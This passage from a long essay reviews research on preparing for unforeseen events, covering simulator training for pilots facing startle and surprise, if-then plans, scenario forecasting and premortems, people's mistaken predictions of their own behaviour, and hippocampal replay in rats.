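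Startle and surprise usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate them in a study of 26 professional pilots. While flying eight simulated scenarios, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. This second task measured how much mental capacity they had left over from flying. The pilots rated their startle from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with answers that were 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for startle and for differences between scenarios.

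Startle had a modest effect compared with the demands of flying. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots answered 257 milliseconds later than in a normal take-off, even after allowing for startle and surprise. Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less, which suggests that experience protects against disruption, but age showed an almost identical correlation and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues also note that their surprises may have been too easy to explain. A pilot who sees a blank display and turns to the backup hasn't had to change frames much.

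### Predictable and varied practice

If drills fail because pilots don't have to recognise the problem, drills that make them recognise it should carry over better. A Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018 tested this with 20 airline pilots. They all practised handling the same kinds of failure for about half an hour, half of them in a predictable way and half in a varied way.

The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of the pilots had flown only a little. If one engine loses power, the other pulls the aircraft to one side. The working engine's propeller also blows air over its own wing, which adds lift there and makes the aircraft roll. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and the other control surfaces, but these work by deflecting air, so they become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots they can't overcome the full power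 of a single engine. Adding power, a natural response when an aircraft feels as if it is falling, then makes the roll worse. The pilot needs to keep the speed up or reduce power on the working engine.

Each pilot flew 14 practice runs. An engine failed during take-off in six of them, the rudder jammed on the way to a low pass over the runway in four, and an engine failed on the way to such a pass in the other four. Before each block of runs, the predictable group learned what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The varied group learned only that something would go wrong. They had to identify the problem on the first run of each pair, and got the explanation before the second. For them, the kinds of failure alternated, and the timing, the wind and the side of the failure kept changing. The varied group took longer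 to identify the problems during practice, so an instructor who saw only the practice might have thought their training was worse.

The main test came afterwards, at a different airport with a short runway and a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each kind of problem but never both together, and they had not practised landing with either.

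| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

The power settings help explain the landings. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they could no longer stop the roll, which made the roll worse. The varied group used less power at low speed and spent more of the final stage with the two engines at different power levels. They also found the events easier to understand and less surprising. A separate test of precise steering showed no difference between the groups, so the varied group had not simply become better at handling the aircraft.

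Varied practice could have this effect in two ways. When the wind, the timing and the failed side keep changing, a pilot can't rely on any of them as a clue to the right response. The relation between power, speed and control stays the same from run to run, and that is what the pilot needs to learn. Mixing the failures also stops pilots from reusing the last answer, so they have to match each problem to its solution. The researchers suggest that this gave the varied group a better frame for understanding uneven power, which shortened their search for an explanation when the test began. Both groups received the explanations, so a difference in instruction on that point does not account for the varied group's advantage. The result resembles that of CAD2RL, where training in varied simulated rooms prepared a flying robot for real ones.

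#### The false airspeed reading

Just before the main test, the same pilots had faced a surprise unrelated to uneven power. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. To notice this, pilots had to compare the reading with other information, such as the aircraft's angle and ground speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also gave similar ratings for surprise, startle and understanding.

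This result matters more for the dispute about rehearsal. The varied group had a large advantage only when the new situation depended on principles it had practised. The main test, like the two-tined wooden fork, was mostly a new combination of familiar things. The false airspeed reading involved a different principle, and practice on engines and rudders didn't clearly help with it. If unpredictable practice had made pilots better at dealing with surprise in general, the varied group should have done better on that test too.

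However, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller general benefit. The averages come from nine pilots in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster for the varied group. These data can't rule out an improvement of half a minute, which would matter in a real aircraft. They do rule out the idea that the huge difference in landings reflects an equally strong general skill.

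The landing result also has limits. Each group had only ten pilots. The practice was brief and the test followed soon after, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next training session. Assignment to groups was not entirely random, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with extra light-aircraft experience into the predictable group to balance experience, though that probably worked against the varied group. Three varied-group pilots lost control during practice, which may have taught them a useful lesson, but the difference remains significant without them. Because every pilot practised the failures in some form, the experiment compares two kinds of rehearsal and doesn't show how pilots with no rehearsal would have done.

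Even so, the result strengthens the case for rehearsal. Varied practice prepares a pilot for every event that depends on the same principle, so it raises *p*, the chance that preparation fits the actual event, even if forecasts don't improve.

#### Practising the approach to danger

Rehearsal can also teach the wrong thing. Pilots learn to respond at the first sign of a stall, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to ignore several alarms first. Some instructors worry that this teaches them to ignore alarms. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of simulator exercise with 40 airline pilots. Half flew into each stall themselves. The others took over from a paused simulation in which the stall was already developing, and had to act at once. All of them then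 faced an unexpected stall when a gust struck as they looked away from the main display.

The pilots who had flown past the alarms into stalls reacted no more slowly than the others (2.4 seconds against 2.5), and they may have become better at telling stalls apart from other problems. None of them mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, while four of the 20 pilots who had taken over from a pause did. But the pilots who had flown into stalls felt more time pressure in the surprise test, and compared with their performance before training, they lowered the nose less forcefully. Landman and colleagues suggest that watching a stall develop helps pilots recognise it, while taking over suddenly helps them act decisively, and they recommend training both. These findings are tentative because most of the differences were small and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting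 for chance findings.

In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), 11 of 13 pilots said training had helped them notice when they had lost their sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Interviews are weak evidence for this, though, because pilots can't report episodes they didn't notice.

Familiarity with the aircraft may matter as well as familiarity with the emergency. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how far trainee pilots strayed from their assigned heading, height and speed. In a single-engine aircraft they knew well, an unexpected stall raised the average error from 0.064 to 0.073 compared with a minor instrument failure. In a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, an engine failure raised it from 0.040 to 0.194, almost five times as high. Familiarity may not explain this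 difference, because the two experiments used different people and different emergencies. An engine failure in a twin-engine aircraft may be harder to handle than a stall in a single-engine one.

### A procedure for any surprise

People who recover from real failures usually have to improvise. Gillen describes a study by Kanse and van der Schaaf (2001) of 50 failures reported by workers at a chemical plant. Detecting the problem involved unplanned actions in 46 of the failures, and 80% of the corrections that workers had to make immediately also involved unplanned actions. Voluntary reports may not be typical of all failures, but the figures suggest that improvisation is common outside aviation too. One way to prepare for it is to rehearse a general approach to surprises.

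Gillen tested training of this kind with 40 two-person crews from a US airline. Every second crew was briefed on the angles and power settings that keep an aircraft under control in an unusual event, and on tracking time and fuel. These crews then practised one low-altitude and one high-altitude event in the simulator, both different from those in the test. In the test, some crews had to abandon a landing unexpectedly when they were low on fuel. Others lost their airspeed and altitude data at high altitude and then heard an engine fire alarm. The trained crews flew significantly better than the untrained ones, and better than the official US standard for airline pilots.

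This is encouraging, especially as Gillen's comparison group had no special training. But the training was less general than it sounds, because the briefing covered the exact angle and power settings that pilots normally use when airspeed data fail. The trained crews had also just practiced more in the simulator. Their gain might therefore come from the flying practice or relevant knowledge rather than a new ability to manage startle.

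A Dutch experiment dealt with part of this problem by giving both groups the same flying practice. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a four-step procedure with the initials COOL:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
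- Outline: work out what makes sense and what doesn't, and form a diagnosis, even if it is only "something is wrong with the pitch".
- Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots heard the same general briefing on startle and surprise and flew the same practice scenarios but did not learn the procedure. Both groups then faced four surprises: a wing flap stuck on one side, heavy cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, a bird strike set off a false stall alarm, and the airspeed indicator gave false readings. The researchers scored each pilot on a list of appropriate actions.

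| Average share of appropriate actions | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as allowing more room for the landing | 60% | 34% |

The procedure improved the pilots' decisions without improving their diagnoses. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved, for example, but those with the procedure more often flew higher than instructed afterwards, which left more room to recover if the nose rose again. The groups in each scenario were too small for single actions to prove much, but the difference in the overall decision score was significant. A general procedure may therefore help people act sensibly when they don't understand a problem, as preparation for an unforeseen event would have to. This result is more promising than that of the false airspeed test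 in the earlier experiment, where varied practice on other failures gave no clear advantage.

The procedure's drawback was worse flying in the first moments. When the flap stuck, four of the 12 pilots with the procedure let the aircraft roll past 40 degrees, while none of the others did. When the cargo shifted, the nose pitched up violently. One pilot took a deep breath, then calmly called out the readings as the nose passed 30 degrees and the stall alarm sounded. Of the eight pilots with the procedure who got into a dangerous nose-up position and whose voice recordings are available, five began to observe before they had recovered. The procedure also didn't make pilots feel calmer. Their average anxiety and mental effort were slightly higher than in the other group, though not significantly.

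The experiment itself may have caused some of this. The pilots had just learned the procedure, had a note of its steps in front of them and knew that the researchers wanted to test it. After months of practice, they might use it more selectively or forget it. Landman and colleagues suggest simplifying it and adding "fly" as a first step. But the pilots had already been told that flying the aircraft came before the procedure, and all of them had agreed. Under pressure, several still started it too early. The procedure doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, but the person using it has to recognise when there is time to stop and think. Landman and colleagues recommend that pilots practise that as well.

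## Plans, imagined scenarios and predictions of one's own behaviour

Most people don't have a flight simulator, so they prepare for trouble only by thinking about it. They decide what to do if an alarm sounds, picture the ways a project could fail, or imagine standing up to a bully. This costs much less than practising in a simulator, but an imagined situation contains only what the person thinks to put in it.

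### If-then plans

Ada's decision to go north if the Middle Bridge closes is what psychologists call an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed such plans in 1993 as a way to get from wanting something to doing it. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) cites an estimate that only about half of those who want to exercise do so. An if-then plan specifies when and how to act, which a goal alone leaves open. Someone who wants to eat more fruit might plan, "If I want a snack, I will eat an apple first."

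These plans seem to work in two ways. They keep the cue active in memory, so people notice it sooner, sometimes even when noticing it interferes with another task. They also link the cue to the response, so the response starts quickly and with little further thought. In a brain-imaging experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 16 people had to press a special button on rare occasions. They did so correctly 76% of the time with an if-then plan and 65% of the time with only a goal. Brain activity was in an area associated with reacting to what appears when they had the plan, and in one associated with deliberate control when they had only the goal.

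If plans spare people some of the effort of self-control, they should help most where self-control is weak. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) found some support for this in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, which combined 42 studies with nearly 13,000 children. Plans helped more in studies with younger children.

Researchers usually express the benefit as *d*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests and found a *d* of 0.65. In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) combined 642 tests and found a smaller *d*. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the detailed figures. The last column below converts each *d* into a percentage, assuming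 results in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Estimate | *d* | Share of non-planners whom the average planner beats |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 review, all outcomes | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2024 review, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2024 review, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2024 review, all outcomes, after the strictest correction for bias | 0.15 | 56% |

The correction matters because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. Another correction method barely changed the average, leaving it at 0.35, so the estimated benefit depends on which method is used, and nobody has settled that choice. The benefit also varies a lot with the task. In one English medical practice, 92% of women who had planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, compared with 69% of the others. But when campaigners phoned voters before Pennsylvania's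 2008 primary and asked them to plan their trip to the polls, turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to get a call and 42.9% among those who were not, though many of those assigned a call never answered. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports an experiment with 877 gym members in which choosing days and times to exercise over the next two weeks did not increase attendance.

### When the planned cue does not come

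Nearly all of these tests measured what people did in the situation their plan named. To find out whether a plan helps elsewhere, researchers have to test people in situations they did not plan for.

In 2016, Brewster and colleagues tested plans to avoid speeding with 139 British drivers in a simulator. Some drivers made plans for the situations they were about to meet, such as after being stuck behind a slow vehicle. Others made the same plans for similar situations, such as after being stuck in stationary traffic, or for dissimilar ones, such as when a traffic light turned against them. Drivers who planned for the same or similar situations sped less than a group that had only read educational messages. Plans for dissimilar situations didn't help, according to Bieleke and colleagues, although the planned actions, such as using a lower gear, would have worked just as well. In Perkins and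 Salomon's terms, the plans produced near transfer but no visible far transfer.

A 2018 laboratory experiment separated how a situation looks from what it requires. Students sorted geometric figures by pressing keys. Half of them made an if-then plan for one figure, such as a plain square, and the other half only set a goal of sorting it fast. The planners responded to that figure in 624 milliseconds on average, compared with 721 for the others. They were also faster with similar-looking figures that needed the same key, but made more mistakes with the remaining figures.

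| Figure on the screen | Errors with only a goal | Errors with an if-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planned figure | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Looks similar, needs the same key | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Looks similar, needs a different key | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Looks different, needs the same key | 9.5% | 16.3% |
| Looks different, needs a different key | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The planners applied their plan to whatever looked like its cue, whether or not the planned response was correct. When a figure looked different, they were more likely to miss that the planned response was correct. Emergencies often combine these problems. The pilots who missed a familiar stall in an unfamiliar form had prepared the right response but were mistaken about when to use it.

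A plan can also make people miss an opportunity that is as good as the planned one. In an experiment by Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), 102 students visited a series of websites to answer questions. Along the way, they could use any site to look up the year the actor Bill Murray was born. Some of them planned to do this when they reached the film database IMDb. When IMDb came up, these students succeeded more often than students who had only the goal. But some students never reached IMDb and could find the answer only on Wikipedia. Among them, the planners did worse than those who had only the goal. Both groups wanted the same fact and could see the same page, so the most likely explanation is that the planners were waiting for IMDb, while the others were still looking for any way to find the answer.

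How much harm this does depends on how easily people drop a plan that isn't working. Legrand and colleagues (2017) tested that by making the planned action unpleasant. Students had to pick matching cards as fast as possible, and one correct card always appeared before the others, but choosing it had a drawback. When the drawback was having to press the space bar repeatedly, students with an if-then plan chose the card about as often at the end of the experiment (77%) as at the start (74%), while students with only a goal went from 73% to 63%. When the card cost them money, the planners' choices of it fell from 72% to 31%. People therefore seem to keep to a plan when the drawback is small but drop it when the drawback is large. That is reassuring, because preparation is far more worthwhile for a planner who abandons a bad plan early. However, these students experienced the drawback many times,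 and a real emergency may offer only one try.

Bieleke and colleagues cite evidence that if-then plans can become less effective when people plan for several cues or add a plan B. A single, broader plan may work better. In a study of 133 British office workers, some planned responses to ten specific obstacles to exercise, such as a closed gym. Others planned the same responses to one general obstacle, feeling tempted not to exercise. Two months later, both groups reported exercising more than before, by similar amounts, while a comparison group reported exercising less. The general plan also covers obstacles that nobody listed, much as the COOL procedure covers surprises that no instructor predicted.

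### Why plans leave things out

Nobody can plan for everything, because the possibilities multiply too fast. Someone with *K* options at each of *N* steps faces *K*<sup>*N*</sup> sequences of actions, so five options at each of ten steps give almost ten million. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people cope by abandoning unpromising sequences early and looking fewer steps ahead.

People also simplify the task itself before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give the example of someone who wants to pull a coffee table across a living room. The person might think about how the table will move but leave out the couch behind them. They would then back into the couch while following a plan that worked in the room they imagined.

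Ho and colleagues describe the best simplification with a formula. Let *c* be the set of causes and effects that a planner keeps in mind, such as "pulling the table moves it". Then

value(*c*) = *U*(π<sub>*c*</sub>) − *C*(*c*),

where π<sub>*c*</sub> is the best plan for a world that contains only those causes and effects, *U* measures how well that plan turns out in the real world, and *C* is the mental cost, here simply the number of items in *c*. Planners who follow the formula keep a detail in mind only if it improves the outcome by more than the effort of thinking about it.

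To find out whether people plan like this, the researchers had 161 participants steer a dot through 12 mazes. Each maze had seven obstacles, and the obstacles, start and goal changed every time. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. An essay with the same title as the paper, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, explains that one can guess whether an obstacle belongs in the simplified maze by asking whether removing it would change the best route. Participants were more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would keep in mind than of the others.

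Awareness ratings are an indirect measure, since people may misremember what they were thinking. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues therefore hid the obstacles as soon as the dot started moving, so that participants had to plan the whole route in advance. The researchers then showed participants two possible positions and asked which one had held an obstacle. Participants were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that were important according to the theory. They had been able to see the whole maze before moving, so the information they left out had been available to them.

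This way of planning is efficient as long as the route stays open. But an obstacle that doesn't affect the best route may affect which detour is best once that route is blocked. Someone who has imagined the route twenty times has left that obstacle out each time. Ho and colleagues didn't block any routes, so they didn't measure how much harder this makes it to find a detour.

The formula also suggests that sensible planners will neglect some emergencies. Suppose that keeping the couch in mind takes 1 unit of effort and that stumbling over it does harm equivalent to 5 units. If the chance of stumbling is *q*, thinking about the couch is worthwhile only if 5*q* > 1, which means *q* is above 20%. If the harm were 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.1%. Planners who judge both the chance and the harm well will therefore prepare for rare disasters but ignore many unlikely problems of moderate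 size.

Planners can only consider causes and effects they already know about. Cleo, whose map could not show a closed bridge, had no way to take the effects of a closure into account.

### Imagining many futures

Scenario exercises are supposed to restore some of the missing possibilities. Consultants who run them ask clients to "imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would", in the words of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in *Mind Wide Open*. Tetlock tried the method on political experts and reported the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

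*Expert Political Judgment* describes almost 20 years of Tetlock's research on forecasts by experts, most of whom did little better than they would have by rating every outcome equally likely. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ones. The foxes made better forecasts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%.

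In the scenario exercise, the experts first gave probabilities for a simple question, such as whether Canada would break up. They then gave a probability for each of many detailed versions of the future, which combined election results, referendums, economic downturns and degrees of hostility between the two sides. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. Those for the detailed versions added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the results still differed from their original probabilities, and their forecasts were no longer more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

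In an invented example, a forecaster thinks a country has an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The forecaster then imagines four different ways it could break up and gives each 15%, because each makes a plausible story. That makes 60% for breaking up and still 80% for staying together, a total of 140%. Dividing both by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100% gives about 43% for breaking up and 57% for staying together. The estimated chance of a break-up has more than doubled only because the forecaster imagined more stories about it.

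This error can distort decisions about what to prepare for. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, preparation is worthwhile if the chance of having foreseen the situation well is above one third. A planner who would have estimated that chance at 20% might estimate it at 43% after an afternoon of imagining scenarios, and would then prepare when it would be better not to. Open-mindedness did not protect the experts, since those most affected were also the most willing to consider other possibilities. Collins concludes that the exercise confused these experts, the "foxes", without making the less open-minded "hedgehogs" any more open to other views.

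Training can teach people to avoid this mistake. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested a training module in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. The module took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Some forecasters in these tournaments were trained to develop scenarios. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, they learned to question their assumptions, look for what drives events, consider the best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up to 100%. That last step targets the error in Tetlock's exercise. The improvement came from a package of advice, though, so we can't tell what imagining scenarios contributed.

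In a "premortem", the members of a team imagine, before starting a project, that it has already failed, and write down why. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated an outcome as certain. The study didn't check whether the reasons were right, though advocates of premortems often cite it as showing that the technique makes people better at identifying the true reasons. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Most plans probably deserve less confidence than their makers have in them, so this result favours the method, but it would be better evidence if somebody had shown that the revised plans worked.

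A premortem also avoids the problem Tetlock found, because nobody has to say how likely each failure is. A team that learns its project depends on a single supplier can find a second one without estimating the chance that the first will go bankrupt. Scenarios may be more useful for finding weaknesses than for forecasting.

One informal exercise illustrates how plans can distort judgements of probability. Raemon, a writer on rationality and AI safety, asked three junior AI alignment researchers to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You by working out a complete plan before making a move. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then put the chance that it was true at about 70%. Each tried three times, and all nine plans failed. A later group that included more experienced people did better, and one of them succeeded at the first attempt.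 The exercise doesn't prove much, because it involved so few people and had no comparison group. The game is also designed to mislead players. They know that every level has a solution, which gives them some reason to believe whatever a solution seems to require, whereas people planning for an unfamiliar future can't be sure that a solution exists.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

When people imagine a situation, they usually imagine themselves in it, and they can misjudge their own behaviour as well as the situation. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Of these women, 62% expected to ask him why he wanted to know or tell him the question was inappropriate, and 68% expected to refuse to answer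 at least one question.

Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised a job as a research assistant and interviewed 50 other women who applied. A male interviewer asked 25 of them the three harassing questions and the rest odd but harmless ones. All 25 women answered every harassing question, though about a third politely asked why he had asked. Women who imagined the interview mostly expected to be angry, while those who experienced it reported more fear than anger.

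When asked what they would do, the women in the first study may have described what a person should do. The applicants may well have agreed with them about that but decided, reasonably, that they needed the job. An imagined interview mainly tests whether someone knows the right response, not whether they can carry it out while afraid and with something to lose. Asking an AI model how it would behave has the same problem. The study doesn't show that preparation fails, since none of the women had prepared. An applicant who had settled on exact words, such as "If he asks about my private life, I will ask how it relates to the job", might have used them. The evidence on if-then plans suggests that this would help more with questions like the expected one than with other forms of harassment.

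Fear is one of several states that people find hard to imagine when they are not in them. George Loewenstein, an economist who studies emotion, calls this the empathy gap between "cold" and "hot" states. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and Loewenstein asked male students whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know. On a scale from 0 to 100, calm students averaged 88 and sexually aroused students averaged 69. Only 35 students took part, and even the aroused ones were only predicting their behaviour.

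Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) came closer to comparing predictions with behaviour. They asked smokers how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette in a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction named less than they later demanded, while those who were already craving one didn't underestimate. All of them had smoked for years and had felt such cravings many times, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. The smokers who underestimated seem to have known what a craving was like but been unable to take it into account when they weren't having one.

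This suggests that people could make imagined preparation more accurate by doing some of it in a state like the one the situation will produce. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (2012), Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated their willingness to perform something embarrassing in public for money when the performance was hypothetical or some time away. Fewer were willing to commit when the researchers first made them afraid or angry. A simulator can produce some of that emotion along with the task, but a person planning calmly at a desk has to remember to allow for it.

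## Whether animals simulate situations they have never met

People can describe what they imagine, even if badly, but researchers have to infer what other animals imagine from behaviour or brain recordings. It helps to ask separately whether animals represent situations they have not experienced, whether those representations guide their behaviour, and whether this helps them when they meet something new. A rat's brain might produce activity that matches an untried route without that activity affecting where the rat goes. Even if it did, the rat might do no better than one that looked around on arrival.

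### Learning a maze before it matters

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. On the eleventh day the researchers put food at the end, and the rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout without being rewarded for it, which psychologists call latent learning.

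In another of their experiments, three routes of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. Rats normally took the shortest open route. When a barrier blocked the shared stretch, most of them backed out and took the longest route without first trying the middle one. Knowing the layout helped them with a new obstacle, but the experiment doesn't show that they had imagined a closure beforehand. They may have worked out the detour at the barrier, as Ben did at the bridge.

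Animals can also find their way without working out a route. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* that habits and a sense of the goal's direction influence navigation too, so tests have to separate them from planning. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned the locations of two food sites and then took a shortcut between them. This suggests they knew where the sites lay relative to each other, but a mouse crossing open ground doesn't need to know which routes are blocked.

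Mice that do have to get round an obstacle may rely on practice. *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations*, by Shamash and colleagues, describes experiments in which an obstacle stood between mice and their shelter. Within 20 minutes, the mice began their escapes by running straight to the obstacle's edge, a place they had memorised during spontaneous practice runs. They kept doing this after the researchers removed the obstacle. Like Ada, they had prepared a good detour and went on using it when the situation changed.

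### Routes in the resting brain

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so a run along a track makes a series of them fire in order. When the animal later sleeps or pauses, the same cells sometimes fire in the same or reverse order within a fraction of a second, which is called replay. Researchers can tell which route a replay represents by comparing it with a map of where each cell normally fires.

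In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found replays of routes that no rat had taken. Their rats ran up the central stem of a figure-eight maze and turned left or right at the top. Some replays ran across the top from one side to the other, according to *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, from the US graduate training programme IGERT. The brain had joined part of one familiar route, played backwards, to part of another, played forwards. The rats also replayed a less-used route more often than their usual one, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reports. The replays across the top are good evidence that rats represent new combinations of familiar paths. But the task never required the rats to run straight across the top, so it can't show that representing that route guided or helped them.

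In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) went further by testing a place that rats had seen but not entered. Four rats ran 20 laps along the stem of a T-shaped track while a see-through barrier kept them out of both arms. An experimenter then put food at the end of one arm, where the rats could see it but not reach it. After at least another hour of rest, the rats entered the arms for the first time. The researchers recorded the order in which place cells fired there, then searched the recordings from the earlier rest periods for bursts of activity in a matching order.

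| Rest period | Arm | Bursts that matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the food | Arm that later held food | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Before seeing the food | Other arm | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| After seeing the food | Arm that had held food | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| After seeing the food | Other arm | 4.4% | 4.2% |

After the rats had seen the food, the bursts matched only the arm containing it more often than chance. The effect is small, with 120 of 1,628 bursts matching compared with about 79 expected by chance. Matches ran in reverse about as often as forwards, although the paper's reviewers noted that a brain representing the way to the food might be expected to favour the forward order. All four rats turned towards that arm first once the barrier was gone, but they had already shown more interest in it when the food appeared. Remembering the food would be enough to explain their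 choice.

Resting activity can also match a later route without forecasting it. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025) recorded rats on a familiar square track, then replaced a straight 50-centimetre section with a U-shaped detour three times as long. Some activity during sleep before the change resembled the activity on the detour, although the rats couldn't have known that a detour was coming. Sequences from that sleep significantly predicted about 14% of the brief cycles of place-cell activity in the first two laps, compared with 5% by chance. Zhou and colleagues used recordings from the detour to choose which sleep sequences to test, so they describe the match as compatibility rather than absolute prediction.

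They explain these matches by proposing that the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns some of them to each new place. Other work fits this explanation. In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, simulated networks with random clusters of connections produced such matches without a preset map. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* reports such matches in young rats raised in spheres, before they had run along a straight track.

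Ready-made sequences could help an animal map a new place quickly, which would be useful preparation. But they contain no information about what the place will be like, so they are not simulations of it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found no such matches for the arm without food, which suggests that seeing the food helped produce the matches. They acknowledge, however, that the rats might simply have been more likely to use ready-made patterns to map an arm they cared about.

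### Replay before a choice

If replay works like planning, it should relate to what the animal does next. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found that it did. Four rats searched a two-metre by two-metre arena with 36 wells. They alternated between finding liquid chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a "home" well that stayed the same all day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every return started from a different well, so each combination of start and goal was new.

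When rats paused away from home, their place cells produced sequences lasting about a tenth of a second. These sequences often ended at the home well and followed the path the rats were about to take more closely than the one they had just taken. This was also true for the new combinations. The experiment links the representation of a new route to later behaviour, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The ground was familiar, and Pfeiffer and Foster didn't test whether the sequences could represent paths round barriers.

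Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (2021). Their rats had to find which of eight arms held a large reward, return to it until it stopped giving the reward, and then search for the next rewarded arm. The rats had to wait 2 to 20 seconds before each choice, which gave them time to plan.

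Replay during these waits was not consistently related to the arm a rat chose next. While rats were searching, about 20% of their replays of distant places showed the arm that had held the reward in the previous round, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance with eight arms. Rats were neither more nor less likely to visit that arm after replaying it. They also replayed places more often when they hadn't visited them recently. Rats replayed the arm they were about to choose at least as often before mistakes as before correct choices, and a statistical model that used the replays to tell mistakes from correct choices did little better than guessing. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories and does not direct the next action.

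They suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the home well because it had rewarded them so often. In their own task, replay of the current goal rose reliably only after about five rewards. Frequent reward may explain some of the earlier result, but not all of it, because the sequences in the arena also matched the coming path when rats were heading somewhere other than home. The tasks also differed in how much planning they needed. An experienced rat facing eight known arms only has to remember which one has the reward, while a rat in the open arena needs a new path.

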